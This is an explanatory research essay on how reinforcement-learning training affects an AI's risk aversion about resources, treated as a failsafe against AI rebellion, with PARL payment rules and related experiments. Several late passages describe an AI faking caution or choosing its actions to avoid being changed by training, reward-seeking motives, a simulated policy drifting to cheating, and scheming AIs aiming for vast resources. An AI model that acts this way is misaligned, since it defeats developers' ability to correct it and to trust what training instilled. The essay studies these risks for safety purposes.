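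If this agent's budget exceeds the largest possible loss multiplied by the number of rounds left, no run of losses can eliminate it. It then behaves risk-neutrally, taking the gamble with the highest average every time.

With a small budget and many rounds ahead, it can become very cautious. Jarne Ornia and colleagues prove that the agent will choose the action most likely to survive the next round if

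β ≥ (ε + v_max − v_min) / v_max.

Here β is the safest action's advantage in survival probability, and ε is the immediate average reward it gives up. The value of the remaining rounds depends on the budget the agent survives with, and v_max and v_min are the highest and lowest such values. In the example above, β is 0.5, ε is 1 and the remaining rounds are always worth 5, so the condition is 0.5 ≥ 0.2 and the agent abstains. A longer horizon usually raises v_max by more than it widens the gap between v_max and v_min, so a smaller survival advantage is enough to justify caution.

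With a small budget and few rounds left, the same objective can make the agent reckless. It cannot lose more than its budget, so larger potential losses don't affect its choice. Economists call this limited liability. Jarne Ornia and colleagues illustrate it with an AI assistant whose budget is a user's accumulated satisfaction, and the user leaves when that satisfaction runs out. The assistant can ask for more detail, give a moderate answer or give a very detailed one. The last column of the table assumes a budget of 10 and one round left.

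| Response | Possible rewards | True average | Average with losses capped at 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask for more detail | 1 for certain | 1 | 1 |
| Moderate answer | 90% chance of 10, 10% chance of −20 | 7 | 8 |
| Very detailed answer | 95% chance of 10, 5% chance of −100 | 4.5 | 9 |

The assistant gives the very detailed answer, although the moderate one has the higher true average. Making the assistant risk-averse about its capped score wouldn't change this, because both answers score either 10 or −10 after the cap, and the very detailed one scores 10 more often. Every agent that prefers a higher score to a lower one therefore ranks the very detailed answer above the moderate one. A user who bears the full loss of 100 would prefer the moderate answer, so caution and the best average can agree on the capped score and still favor the worse answer for the user.

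A larger penalty for the worst outcome would change nothing, because the cap already cuts off everything beyond 10. Jarne Ornia and colleagues conclude that the designer should instead raise the reward for an action that cannot lead to that outcome, such as asking for more detail. A longer horizon also helps. In their example, the agent stops choosing the risky answer once the conversation length passes a threshold somewhere between 100 and 200 rounds.

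Five language models also played a simpler game. A player with $1 chooses in each round between a sure $1 and a coin flip that wins or loses $10, and stops when the money runs out. Over three rounds, the best plan starts with the coin flip, for an expected final wealth of about $6.88, against $6.50 for starting with the sure dollar. Over ten rounds, it is better to start with the sure dollar. Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3 found the better opening in both games when the prompt allowed them as much computation as they needed. When the prompt asked for a quick answer, they took the sure dollar in the short game too. Two models without extended reasoning took the sure dollar in both games. Because the prompts told the models to maximize expected returns, this small test shows how well they could plan and is weak evidence of their own attitudes to risk.

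Jarne Ornia and colleagues call the survival-seeking behaviour risk-averse, but note that risk aversion is usually defined by the shape of the utility function. An agent that avoids gambles only because they threaten its future rewards will start taking them when its budget grows or the end of the task approaches, even if training on expected return has not removed any aversion to risk.

### Random moves near a cliff

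A learning agent's own randomness can also make caution better on average. Reinforcement learning agents usually act at random some of the time so that they try actions they would otherwise overlook. This matters in the well-known cliff-walking task from the *Q-learning* section of Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's textbook on reinforcement learning. An agent crosses a grid from a start to a goal, with a cliff between them. It loses 1 point for each move and 100 points for stepping off the cliff, which also sends it back to the start. The shortest route runs along the edge, and the agent chooses its next move at random 10% of the time.

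On the usual grid of four rows and twelve columns, the edge route takes 13 moves, and a route one row further from the cliff takes 15. A quarter of the random moves go towards the cliff, so each of the ten steps along the edge carries a 2.5% chance of a fall. Ignoring other detours, an agent on the edge route has about a 22% chance of falling at least once, and falls lower its return by about 25 points on average. The longer route adds only two moves and avoids most of that loss.

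Sutton and Barto compare two algorithms on this task. Sarsa estimates the value of what the agent does, including its random moves, and learns a safer route. Q-learning estimates the value of the best policy without random moves and learns the edge route. During training it earns less than Sarsa because the agent keeps falling. Policy-gradient methods can also reinforce the safer route, since J(θ) averages over episodes that include the policy's own randomness.

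If the designer gradually removes the randomness, both algorithms converge to the edge route. The agent's attitude to risk need not have changed. Without random moves, the edge route loses exactly 13 points and carries no risk, so even a very risk-averse agent would take it.

Caution and the best average coincide when the agent explores a lot and when it doesn't explore at all, but they conflict at some rates in between. When the agent moves at random 0.6% of the time, for example, falls from the edge lower its return by about 1.5 points on average, while the detour lowers it by 2, so expected-return training favours the edge. A CARA agent with α = 0.01 per point would give up about 2.5 points to avoid the same risk, so it would still take the detour.

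The textbook section *On-Policy Learning* has another example, in which going up takes the agent towards a state where random moves are very dangerous. It gives these values for the agent's first move:

| Learning method | Value of going right | Value of going up |
|---|---|---|
| Sarsa, 20% random moves | 9.27 | 7.90 |
| Sarsa, 10% random moves | 13.04 | 13.95 |
| Q-learning | 19.48 | 23.28 |

Sarsa favours the cautious move when a fifth of the agent's moves are random and the dangerous move when only a tenth are. Q-learning favours the dangerous move regardless, because its estimates do not depend on how often the agent explores.

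Caution lasts longer if the randomness is permanent. Shani, Efroni and Mannor (2018), in *Exploration Conscious Reinforcement Learning Revisited*, study policies that are optimal for an agent that will always explore in a fixed way, and show that finding one amounts to solving a modified version of the original task. The random moves then act like a slippery floor, so staying away from the edge gives the highest average return.

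### When pass-or-fail grading stops helping

Two-valued returns protect risk aversion most fully, but a task graded pass or fail may have more than two possible returns. Forethought notes that developers typically adjust the score with length penalties, rewards for correct formatting or rewards for intermediate steps.

A length penalty can make the choice between a short answer and a long one a trade-off between risk and return. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, short answers are correct 70% of the time and long ones 80%, and long answers incur a fixed penalty. Expected-return training favours the long answer if the penalty is below 0.10, while a CARA agent with α = 1 per point favours it up to a penalty of about 0.12. Their choices differ only for penalties between 0.10 and 0.12, so a length penalty means the two no longer always agree, but it may create little conflict.

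Other scoring rules create a much larger gap between caution and the best average. Suppose a model earns 1 point for a right answer, loses 1 for a wrong one and gets 0 for declining to answer. It maximizes its average score by answering whenever it is more than 50% confident. The same CARA agent would answer only when it was more than 73% confident. Expected-return training would push that agent to also answer when its confidence was between 50% and 73%.

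Partial credit has a similar effect. A programming agent might choose between a repair that always passes six of ten tests and a rewrite that passes all ten tests 70% of the time and none otherwise. If the score is the fraction of tests passed, the rewrite averages 0.7 and the repair earns 0.6. The rewrite's certainty equivalent for the CARA agent is only 0.58, so the agent prefers the repair, but training pushes it towards the rewrite. If the grader required all ten tests, the repair would always fail, and the agent's preference and training would both favour the rewrite. If six were enough, both would favour the repair.

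Discounting can also turn a single pass-or-fail grade into many possible returns. If each step of delay reduces the value of success by 10%, a certain success on the fifth step is worth about 0.66, while a 70% chance of succeeding on the first step averages 0.70. Expected-return training favours the quick attempt, but the CARA agent prefers the certain success because its certainty equivalent for the quick attempt is again 0.58.

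Even with exactly two returns, the protection covers only risk aversion in return. Suppose an AI runs a simulated business and passes if it makes at least $100. It passes half the time if it takes the half chance of $100 and never if it takes the sure $40, so training teaches it to gamble. An AI that was risk-averse about money at α = 0.01 would have preferred the $40. If the pass mark were $30, training would teach the AI to take the $40, because it would then always pass. A developer who wants to protect risk aversion in resources therefore has to consider which gambles help the AI to pass.

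Such problems may become more common. Forethought expects developers to train future AIs in many environments with more than two grades, because most economically valuable work can succeed to different degrees. For example, reports can be more or less accurate, and businesses can be more or less profitable.

### What conflict-free training leaves unchanged

When risk-averse and risk-neutral agents would behave identically in a task, expected-return training neither directly reduces risk aversion nor teaches it. This happens when a task has only two possible returns, because both agents then maximize the chance of the higher one. Such tasks are an obstacle for Forethought's proposal to teach risk aversion through payments tied to reward, which cannot work when only two payments are possible. Forethought suggests letting the AI bet on its own success, which would make risk-averse and risk-neutral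 AIs behave differently.

Tasks with a danger of elimination reward caution, but a risk-neutral agent that understands the danger will be just as cautious. Researchers who want a model to be risk-averse about resources have therefore trained for it specifically. Dhoot and colleagues used 960 open-ended decision problems to train each model to imitate a copy of itself whose instructions described a risk-averse character.

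Tests of current models are consistent with much of their training leaving risk attitudes unchanged, but they cannot confirm it. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026) reports that Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Opus 5 had risk premiums of about 5% of a gamble's average value at the lowest stakes, rising to roughly 15% at $10 million. GPT 5.6 Sol was risk-neutral at $10 and had a premium of about 8% at the highest stakes. The paper suggests that the models may be reproducing human patterns in their training data. Without measurements from before and after reinforcement learning, these figures cannot show whether it raised, lowered or preserved the models' risk aversion. The premiums are also far smaller than those implied by Forethought's α = 0.01, at which a 50% chance of $1,000 has a premium of 86% of its average value.

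Tasks in which caution and the best average coincide do not oppose the push towards gambling from other tasks. Suppose 95% of the training tasks, such as mathematics problems, don't affect how often a policy gambles, and the other 5% offer a choice between $40 for certain and a 50% chance of $100. If the policy gambles half the time, the gradient on its log-odds of gambling is 2.5 in the 5% of tasks that offer the choice, and 0.125 averaged over all tasks. Adding more mathematics problems would shrink the average further, but it would remain positive, so the policy would continue to drift towards the gamble.

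## Designing payments so that the conflict never arises

Capability training works against risk aversion about money when the training score rises in proportion to money. Developers can avoid this by choosing a score that rises more slowly as the sums get larger, or by keeping the score and changing how much money the AI receives for it. Either way, they want the policy with the highest average score to be the one that an agent who is risk-averse about money would choose.

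### Scoring money on a curve

Suppose an AI runs a simulated business and its return is 100 × u(w), where w is its final bank balance and u is the CARA utility function with α = 0.01. A sure $40 then earns 32.97 points, and a 50% chance of $100 earns 31.61 on average. For a policy that gambles half the time, the gradient is 0.25 × (31.61 − 32.97) = −0.34, so training makes it more cautious. When the return was one point per dollar, the gradient was +2.5.

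Any concave score, in which each extra dollar adds fewer points than the last, has a similar effect. The expected return is then the expected utility of money, so the policy that maximizes it is the one an agent with that utility function would choose. That policy is risk-neutral in points and risk-averse in dollars. Forethought suggests scoring AIs this way in open-ended environments where they can make money.

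The curve has to apply to total wealth. If the developer applied it to each payment separately and added up the results, ten payments of $10 would earn 95.2 points and one payment of $100 only 63.2, so the AI would learn to collect its income in small pieces. A developer who wants to give reward at every step can instead score the change in utility, u(new balance) − u(old balance). These changes add up to u(final balance) − u(starting balance), however the income arrives.

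A curved score has drawbacks. A balance of $500 earns 99.3 points and $1,000 earns just under 100, so an AI that learned to double its profits at that level would gain less than one point. The AI would also learn to be cautious with the business's money, though its developer may want it to be cautious only with the AI's own money. A curved score also requires a task that produces money, which mathematics problems do not.

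### Paying the AI according to its return

Forethought's more ambitious design, Payment-Augmented Reinforcement Learning (PARL), instead leaves the reward function unchanged. The developer pays the AI real money that depends on the reward. The AI sees each payment as it arrives and can spend the money as it likes, subject to safety checks. The developer sizes the payments so that the AI's utility from money rises linearly with its return.

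To derive the payment rule, let rₜ be the reward at step t and Pₜ the payment at that step. Let A₀ be the AI's starting wealth and Aₜ its wealth after step t, with every payment discounted to its value at the start of the episode. If the AI discounts future payments by a factor η per step, then

Aₜ = Aₜ₋₁ + ηᵗ⁻¹Pₜ.

Training may discount later rewards too, by a factor γ per step, so the return R is the sum of γᵗ⁻¹rₜ over the episode. The developer requires each step to raise the AI's utility by its discounted reward times a positive constant β:

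u(Aₜ) − u(Aₜ₋₁) = βγᵗ⁻¹rₜ.

When we add these equations over all the steps, the intermediate utilities cancel. Writing w for the AI's wealth at the end, we get

u(w) = βR + u(A₀), and therefore E[u(w)] = βE[R] + u(A₀).

A policy with a higher expected return now also has a higher expected utility of money. The gradient of one is β times the gradient of the other, so they point in the same direction. For an agent with this utility function, the mean gap at its preferred policy is zero.

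It remains to find the payment. With CARA utility, the requirement for each step becomes

exp(−αAₜ₋₁) − exp(−αAₜ) = βγᵗ⁻¹rₜ.

Dividing by exp(−αAₜ₋₁) gives

1 − exp(−αηᵗ⁻¹Pₜ) = βγᵗ⁻¹rₜ exp(αAₜ₋₁),

and solving for the payment gives

Pₜ = −(1/(αηᵗ⁻¹)) × ln(1 − βγᵗ⁻¹rₜ exp(αAₜ₋₁)).

If there is no discounting and the AI starts with nothing, its total payment is −(1/α) ln(1 − βR). The table uses α = 0.01 and β = 0.005.

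| Return | Total payment | Rate of pay per further point |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $0.00 | $0.50 |
| 50 | $28.77 | $0.67 |
| 100 | $69.31 | $1.00 |
| 150 | $138.63 | $2.00 |
| 190 | $299.57 | $10.00 |

The rate of pay rises because each extra dollar adds less utility than the last, so matching each extra point takes more dollars.

A sure return of 50 and an even chance of 0 or 100 have the same expected return, so training does not push the policy toward either. The sure return pays $28.77 and the gamble pays $34.66 on average. A CARA agent with α = 0.01 is also indifferent, because its risk premium for the gamble equals the $5.89 difference.

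Payments depend on what the AI has already earned. If it earns its 100 points as two rewards of 50, the first pays $28.77 and the second $40.55. If it then loses 50 points, the same rule gives a fine of $40.55, which takes its wealth back to $28.77.

The rule fails if the quantity inside the logarithm reaches zero. In the example this happens at a return of 200, where the payment would have to be infinite because the AI would have reached the upper limit of CARA utility. Forethought therefore caps both the reward at each step and the AI's wealth, and chooses a β small enough to keep the logarithm defined. The two rankings match only if the same cap applies to the reward used in training and the reward used to calculate payments. If the developer capped only the latter, training would still favour returns above the cap, even though the AI earned nothing more for them.

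### Which attitudes the payments correct

A PARL-trained AI that cares about money will do best if its attitude to risk matches the one built into the payment rule. Suppose the AI can choose between a sure return and an even chance of 0 or 100 points, and decides by comparing what each would pay.

| Attitude to money | Takes the sure return if it is above |
|---|---|
| Risk-neutral | 58.6 |
| CARA with α = 0.01 | 50.0 |
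| CARA with α = 0.02 | 41.9 |

The sure return has a higher average than the gamble when it is above 50. The risk-neutral AI loses points by gambling when the sure return is between 50 and 58.6, and the most cautious AI loses points by taking the sure return when it is between 41.9 and 50. Training discourages both mistakes. When one point was worth one dollar, the same kind of training pushed a risk-averse AI towards risk-neutrality.

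How much an AI's attitude to money matters depends on β. If β were 0.0005, the gamble would pay at most $5.13, and a risk-averse agent behaves almost risk-neutrally over such small sums. The risk-neutral AI would then choose wrongly only when the sure return was between 50 and 50.6. A developer who chooses a tiny β because they expect very high returns in some tasks will teach the AI almost nothing about risk in the other tasks.

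The payment rule depends on the AI's wealth, but with CARA utility the developer doesn't need to know it. If the developer starts the running total at zero when the AI really has A₀ dollars, the AI's expected utility is 1 − exp(−αA₀) × (1 − βE[R]), which still increases linearly with expected return. Independent income from elsewhere changes only the factor multiplying (1 − βE[R]).

The conflict can return if an AI has other income that depends on the same luck as the task. Imagine two copies of an AI trading in one simulated market, where a bold strategy earns both of them 100 points or both of them nothing. A copy that cares about their combined pay faces twice the stakes, so it behaves like an agent with α = 0.02 and would accept a sure 41.9 points each instead. Training would still favour the bold strategy, which averages 50. The developer could remove this conflict by paying both copies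 from one running total, but β would have to be smaller because their combined return could reach 200.

### Giving pass-or-fail tasks more than two payments

PARL cannot teach risk aversion where only two payments are possible, so Forethought relies on length penalties, bets and other adjustments to create more.

Length penalties may have only a slight effect on an AI's attitude to money. Suppose, as before, that short answers are correct 70% of the time and long ones 80%, but that a correct answer now earns 100 points. With the payments in the table, the long answer scores higher on average, and the target AI prefers it, if the penalty is below 10 points. An AI that is risk-neutral about money switches to short answers at a penalty of about 8, because the penalty keeps long answers from reaching the highest-paid scores. It therefore loses points through its attitude to money only when the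 penalty is between 8 and 10.

Bets on the AI's own success can distinguish the target AI from a risk-neutral one much more clearly. Suppose a pass earns 100 points and a fail 50, and the AI may stake 50 points at even odds on passing. If it bets, it ends up with 150 points for a pass and none for a fail. Betting raises its expected return only when its chance of passing is above 50%, and the target AI bets in exactly those cases. The risk-neutral AI bets whenever its chance is above 29%, because 150 points would pay it $138.63. Training would discourage every bet it made when its chance of passing was between 29% and 50%.

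The developer only has to record the bet and the result and apply the payment rule to the points earned, without knowing how confident the AI was. However, the result of the bet has to count towards the reward, so in these tasks PARL no longer leaves the reward function completely unchanged.

### Training on stated gambles

Forethought also describes a more direct method, Resource Lottery Training. The developer offers the AI a choice between gambles with real prizes and trains it to choose the one with the highest expected utility under the target function. The developer then runs the chosen gamble and lets the AI spend what it wins.

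For example, the AI might choose between a sure $4 and a 50% chance of $10. At α = 0.01 the gamble has a certainty equivalent of $4.88, so the AI should gamble. With prizes ten times larger, it should take the sure $40. If the training gambles did not vary in size, the AI might simply learn to prefer certainty or gambling. Forethought would also vary the probabilities, the number of options, the kind of resource and the AI's starting wealth.

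When the developer uses reinforcement learning in Resource Lottery Training, the reward depends on the choice, not on how the gamble turns out. The right choice always earns the same reward, so caution and expected return don't conflict within these tasks. But Resource Lottery Training can occupy only part of a training run, and the conflict remains in the capability tasks that fill the rest, which may undo its effect. PARL applies to the capability tasks themselves.

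The second difference is that PARL does not require anyone to know the odds, because it bases payments on the rewards the AI actually earns, and the environment determines how often good and bad outcomes occur. To reward the right choice between gambles, the developer has to know how likely the AI thinks each outcome is, which is easiest when the question states the odds. An AI trained on such questions might learn to be cautious when the odds are stated but stay bold when it has to judge them for itself, as it would when considering a rebellion.

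Researchers have already tried something close to Resource Lottery Training, with hypothetical prizes. Zhang, Okoroafor and colleagues (2026), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models*, trained models on low-stakes gambles and found that the caution they learned carried over only partly to much higher stakes. Dhoot and colleagues repeated three of the methods to compare with their own. One used 1,000 worked answers that followed CARA with α = 0.01. Another used 600 pairs of answers and taught the model to prefer the CARA answer to the one with the highest average payoff. The third replaced 300 of the 1,000 worked examples with questions in which two or three options tied for best. When asked to divide a budget freely instead of choosing from a menu, models trained in these ways often answered in the format of their training questions and put the whole budget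 into the gamble. This supports Forethought's worry that an AI may learn caution only for the kind of question it trained on.

### An AI that ignores its payments

PARL makes expected return and expected utility rank all policies alike, but this does not show that training will produce an AI with that utility function. An AI that ignores its payments and tries to earn as much reward as possible also takes a sure return over the even chance of 0 or 100 when the sure return is above 50, as the CARA agent does. The two earn the same return in every task, so the expected-return gradient does not favour either of them.

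PARL therefore removes the penalty for being risk-averse about money, and it penalizes AIs that pursue money with the wrong attitude to risk. It does not select for caring about money. The payments may help an AI that cares only about reward, since it can infer from them how well it is scoring.

AI safety researchers take the possibility of such an AI seriously. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* describes a reward-seeker as an AI that cares only about the reward for its current actions. Redwood Research's *Fail safe(r) at alignment by channeling reward-hacking into a "spillway" motivation* tentatively proposes giving AIs a harmless form of reward-seeking, so that flawed training strengthens that motive instead of a worse one. In *Early-stage empirical work on “spillway motivations”*, the models are meant to want both to do what their developers intend and to get a high "score"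 on the current task. During training, the score is the same as the reward. After training, developers tell the model that its score is 1 whatever it does, hoping that only the first motive will then guide it.

A model that strongly wanted a high score would do as well under PARL as a model that was risk-averse about money. The two would need different handling after training, because a promise of $394 might persuade the risk-averse model and have no effect on the one that wanted score.

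Resource Lottery Training has a milder form of the same weakness. A reward-seeker can pass it without caring about the prizes, but it has to work out which option a CARA agent would choose. Under PARL, it can pass without thinking about risk in money at all. This is a reason to combine the two methods, which Forethought says developers could do.

Forethought expects an AI trained with PARL to care about its pay because it would already want resources. Money and computing power help with almost any goal, and many training tasks require an AI to acquire resources, so training may give AIs a desire for resources whether or not developers pay them. PARL would then shape the existing desire.

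Forethought also considers an AI that wants only to make paperclips, values each extra paperclip equally, and can turn every dollar into one more. If it is rational and well informed, it will be risk-neutral about money and lose points under PARL. To stop losing points, it would have to change its goals, acquire false beliefs about what money can buy, or become irrational. False beliefs and irrationality would hurt its performance in other tasks, so Forethought conjectures that the shaping would change its goals.

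But the AI could also stop losing points without changing its goals, by choosing its actions during training for their reward rather than their pay. An AI might do this deliberately if it understood that training would otherwise change it.

### Faked caution and competing motives

In a forum discussion of the proposal, one critic argued that an AI could fake risk aversion during training, much as it could fake any other intended goal. Thornley replied that developers might instil risk aversion before the AI could fake it, because it is simpler than most such goals and probably quicker to learn. As evidence that risk aversion is quick to learn, Forethought cites an experiment by Jan Betley and colleagues in which one pass through 32 examples made GPT-4o choose cautiously between gambles and report that it was risk-averse.

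That experiment shows how quickly a model's choices and its description of itself can change. It is weaker evidence of what the model would do if it had a real chance to gain a great deal. A tendency that 32 examples can create may also be easy for later training to remove, which makes PARL's continuous payments more useful. But the reply still depends on the AI becoming risk-averse first. Forethought accepts that an AI that is already scheming and places a high value on vast resources will try to get through risk-aversion training unchanged.

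The same critic also argued that risk aversion would clash with motives developers want an AI to have. An AI that helped run a company worth trillions of dollars, or tried to negotiate a slowdown in AI development, would sometimes have to take risks to gain resources. If it cared about the outcome for its own sake, the critic argued, it could not be as cautious about resources as the proposal requires.

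Thornley answered that the proposal concerns the AI's own resources, and that people who are risk-averse with their own money still run companies and negotiate treaties. He also described risk aversion as a failsafe. Developers would still aim first for an AI with good goals, and would need its risk aversion only if they failed.

To keep risk-aversion training from damaging those good goals, Thornley suggested telling the AI, during the training gambles, to choose the option with the highest expected utility under the target function. An AI that wanted to follow instructions could then make the right choices without changing its goals, but so could an AI that was faking obedience. The instruction protects good motives by giving the AI a reason to choose cautiously other than its own attitude to money, which also makes its choices weaker evidence of risk aversion.

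A supporter of the proposal suggested that PARL would affect an AI's motives only locally, because it changes so little about training. Thornley agreed that many of the AI's other motives might stay the same, but pointed out that a failsafe has to work in situations very different from those in training, so in that sense its effects must be global.

There is some evidence that training an AI to be risk-averse also changes its other preferences. Dhoot and colleagues used a written description of a cautious character, without payments, and all four of their models became more inclined to prefer immediate rewards to later ones. PARL would train the AI differently and might not have this side effect. But if it did make the AI more short-sighted, the AI might also discount future payments more heavily than the payment rule assumes. Expected return and expected utility would then no longer rank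 policies identically in tasks that pay at different times.

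## Flat optima, ties and local optima

Under PARL, an AI that is risk-averse about money earns the same return as one that ignores its payments. A cautious policy and a bold one can also tie, in which case a risk-averse agent loses no return by being cautious.

People also call a return "flat" when it has a single best policy and falls slowly on either side, but this differs from an exact tie. The expected-return gradient is zero along an exact tie. Around a shallow peak it is small near the top, but a risk-averse agent may not stay near the top. At a local optimum, every small change lowers the expected return even though a better policy exists further away, so the gradient pushes a nearby policy back toward it.

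### Exact ties

If the sure $40 in the running example becomes a sure $50, the average payoff is $50 no matter how often the policy gambles. The gradient is zero at every probability of gambling, so an agent with α = 0.01 can avoid the gamble's $12.01 risk premium without lowering its average return.

Cen and colleagues set up a near tie in a version of the cliff-walking task. The agent earned +1 for reaching the goal and −1 for falling, either of which ended the episode, and some of its moves went in a random direction. The researchers adjusted the randomness and the discounting until the short route along the edge and the safer detour had similar average returns. They then trained one policy with their stochastic-dominance method and another with REINFORCE. The policies' average returns were 0.484 and 0.479, apparently in that order. The dominance-trained policy had smaller average shortfalls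 at every target, and the REINFORCE policy fell more often.

Caution therefore did not measurably reduce expected return in this task, but ordinary training still did not produce a cautious policy. The experiment did not test whether REINFORCE would have removed caution from an already cautious policy.

### What moves a policy along a tie

A policy usually reaches a tie while it is still learning to avoid worse options, and that learning can shift the balance between the tied options. For example, a softmax policy might choose a sure $50 with probability 0.5, a 50% chance of $100 with probability 0.3, and a sure $20 with probability 0.2. Its average payoff is $44, so the two best options both have an advantage of 6. Each option's logit grows at a rate equal to its probability times its advantage, so the log-odds of choosing the sure $50 over the gamble grow at a rate of (0.5 − 0.3) × 6 =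 1.2.

Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, prove that when softmax gradient ascent acts on tied best options and at least one worse option, the ratio between the probabilities of a more likely and a less likely best option keeps growing. *Multi-Reward Hacking* (2026) shows a similar result for the average dynamics of GRPO with two equally rewarded actions and a worse one. The probability of whichever tied action starts out more likely approaches one, but if the two start equally likely, they stay equally likely.

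In the example, the exact gradient gives these results:

| Probability of the sure $20 | Caution's share of the other choices |
|---|---|
| 20% (start) | 62.5% |
| 1% | 79% |
| 0.1% | 90% |

This favors caution in a policy that is already risk-averse. If the policy had started with an equally strong preference for gambling, the gradient would have favored gambling just as strongly.

A near-tie can look the same at first. If the cautious option pays $49 instead of $50, its log-odds over the gamble still initially grow at a rate of 0.8. Once the policy has almost stopped taking the $20, however, the $1 difference determines the direction, and training gradually replaces caution with gambling. The AI safety group Geodesic simulated a similar reversal, in which doing a task faithfully earned 0.8 on average and cheating earned 1. When cheating was rare at the start, the policy learned the faithful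 method first and switched to cheating only after much more training.

Geodesic also applied the model to motives. It compared two patterns of thought that earned the same reward in training but led to different behaviour elsewhere. They produced identical training curves, and the pattern that was initially more common came to dominate. If the same holds for PARL, whether an AI ends up caring about its payments could depend largely on whether the tendency to care about them or to ignore them was stronger before training.

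Sampling noise can move a policy even when the gradient is exactly zero. With only the sure $50 and the half chance of $100, and a baseline of $50, each win pushes the policy towards gambling and each loss pushes it away. The pushes cancel on average, but any particular run of luck moves the policy. Their size depends on how often it already gambles:

| Probability of gambling | Standard deviation of one episode's contribution to the gradient |
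|---|---|
| 10% | 14.2 |
| 50% | 17.7 |
| 90% | 4.7 |

A policy that gambles 90% of the time moves about a third as far per episode as one that gambles 10% of the time, so it tends to stay where it is longer. Averaging over more episodes reduces this random movement. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) compares the movement to genetic drift, the random change in gene frequencies in a small population, and finds that the fluctuations shrink with the square root of the number of responses sampled per prompt.

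When rewards are certain, as with two correct solutions to a mathematics problem, GRPO stops changing the policy once every sampled response is correct, because their advantages are then all zero. Before that, chance can determine which solution the policy comes to favour. In *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization*, Lochab, Li and Zhang (2026) trained a small softmax policy with three correct outputs and several incorrect ones. Even when all outputs started out equally likely, GRPO amplified whichever correct output it happened to sample most, and the policy collapsed arbitrarily onto one of the three. The other correct outputs rarely recover, because they are seldom sampled. An output with a probability of 1% has only a 15% chance of appearing in a group of 16.

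Researchers disagree about whether GRPO's average update also favors the leading option. Lochab and colleagues find that it does. Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar (2026), in *The Reasoning-Creativity Trade-off*, find that it preserves the odds between equally good options, so only noise concentrates the policy on one of them. Their results differ because they model the update differently. Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar use replicator dynamics, in which the log-odds between two options change at a rate equal to the difference in their advantages, which is zero in a tie. A gradient step on the logits multiplies each advantage by the option's probability, which gives the leader a larger increase. A neural network shares its parameters across many choices, so it may not follow either model exactly. The theory of sampled updates is also incomplete, because the convergence proof in *Small steps no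 more* (2025) assumes that no two options have the same average reward.

Weight decay, which steadily shrinks a network's parameters towards zero, can also shift a policy when gambling and caution have equal expected returns. If the only parameter is the log-odds of gambling, weight decay pulls the policy towards gambling half the time. A policy that is cautious 90% of the time would be cautious only 75% of the time once its log-odds had halved. In a large network, zero weights do not generally correspond to even odds, so weight decay could make the policy more or less cautious. An entropy bonus, a reward for keeping choices varied, pulls more directly towards even odds.

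### Staying near the starting policy

Some evidence suggests that reinforcement learning changes a policy no more than it needs to. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared it with supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate given answers. They trained a three-billion-parameter language model on mathematics, science questions and tool use, and a robot-control model on picking up a can. The reinforcement learning used success or failure as the reward and had no penalty for moving away from the starting policy. As the models trained with it improved on the new task, their scores on unrelated tests hardly fell. Supervised fine-tuning reached similar accuracy on the new task but lowered those scores much more.

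The best predictor of forgetting was the KL divergence between the starting and trained policies on the new task, a measure of how much their probability distributions differ. It explained 96% of the variation in forgetting in a small digit-recognition experiment and 71% in the language models. Measures of how far the network's weights had moved explained only 34–58% in the digit experiment. The finding is therefore about staying close in behaviour, and the parameters may still move a long way. Shenfeld and colleagues also found that weight decay had no significant effect on their results with the language models.

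The usual explanation is that the algorithm learns from the model's own responses. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), the model samples outputs to which it already assigns fairly high probability, so each update stays near the current policy. Many small updates can still add up to a large change.

Shenfeld and colleagues also prove, under idealized conditions, that policy-gradient training with two-valued rewards reaches the optimal policy with the smallest KL divergence from the starting policy. That policy drops the failing options and keeps the relative odds of the successful ones. In the example with the sure $20, if both better options count as successes, it would choose caution 62.5% of the time. Its KL divergence would be 0.22, compared with 0.69 for a policy that is always cautious. This result differs from the growing ratio that Barzdukas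 and colleagues found because the proof assumes that each update fits the policy to the current distribution of successful responses, either exactly or with errors that add up to a finite total. Ordinary training takes a small gradient step instead. Shenfeld and colleagues acknowledge that neural networks do not generally meet the proof's conditions.

The proof covers the easiest case for risk aversion, because with two-valued rewards all agents already agree about which policies are best, whatever their attitude to risk. When bold choices have a higher average return, the nearest mean-optimal policy is still bold. Staying close to the starting policy might then protect caution in other tasks, but Shenfeld and colleagues tested knowledge, reasoning and coding, and did not measure attitudes to risk.

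The experiment by Barzdukas and colleagues gives a reason for doubt. They fine-tuned a small language model to answer as one of two characters, each about half the time. "Alice" answered questions labelled A correctly and refused those labelled B, and "Bob" did the opposite. The two sets of questions differed only in their labels. After reinforcement learning on the A questions, the model almost always answered as Alice. Its accuracy rose from 40% to 63% on the A questions and fell from 40% to zero on the B questions. The training only had to make the model favor one of two kinds of answer it already gave to the A questions, but it also changed how the model answered the B questions.

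Learning from the model's own responses may not be enough to keep its behaviour varied, either. *Explore More, Drift Less* (2026) reports policy entropy, a measure of how varied a policy's choices are, for agents trained on long interactive tasks. With strictly up-to-date samples and a penalty for moving away from a reference policy, entropy was 0.217 after 90 steps. Without the penalty, it fell to 0.038. It also fell to 0.036 in a run with slightly outdated samples, but that run differed in other ways, including batch size.

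### Shallow peaks

When one policy is best on average but its neighbours are nearly as good, it may seem that training would barely disturb a cautious policy. To test this, let δ be a policy's displacement from the mean-optimal policy in the cautious direction, and suppose that the average return near the peak is

J = J* − (h/2)δ².

Here J* is the highest average return, and h is the curvature, which is small for a flat peak. Moving in the cautious direction also reduces risk. Let r be the rate at which half the variance falls as δ grows, and let λ be the agent's coefficient of risk aversion. By Pratt's approximation, the risk premium then falls at a rate of λr. The agent chooses δ to maximize

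J* − (h/2)δ² + λrδ.

Setting the derivative to zero gives a chosen displacement of

δ = λr/h.

At that point the agent loses (h/2)(λr/h)² = λ²r²/(2h) of average return. The slope of the average return back towards the peak is h × λr/h = λr, which does not depend on the curvature h. An agent facing a flatter peak moves further from it, to a point where the slope is the same.

If δ changes at a rate equal to the gradient, then dδ/dt = −hδ, and the displacement decays from its starting value δ₀ as

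δ(t) = δ₀ exp(−ht).

The table uses λr = 0.1.

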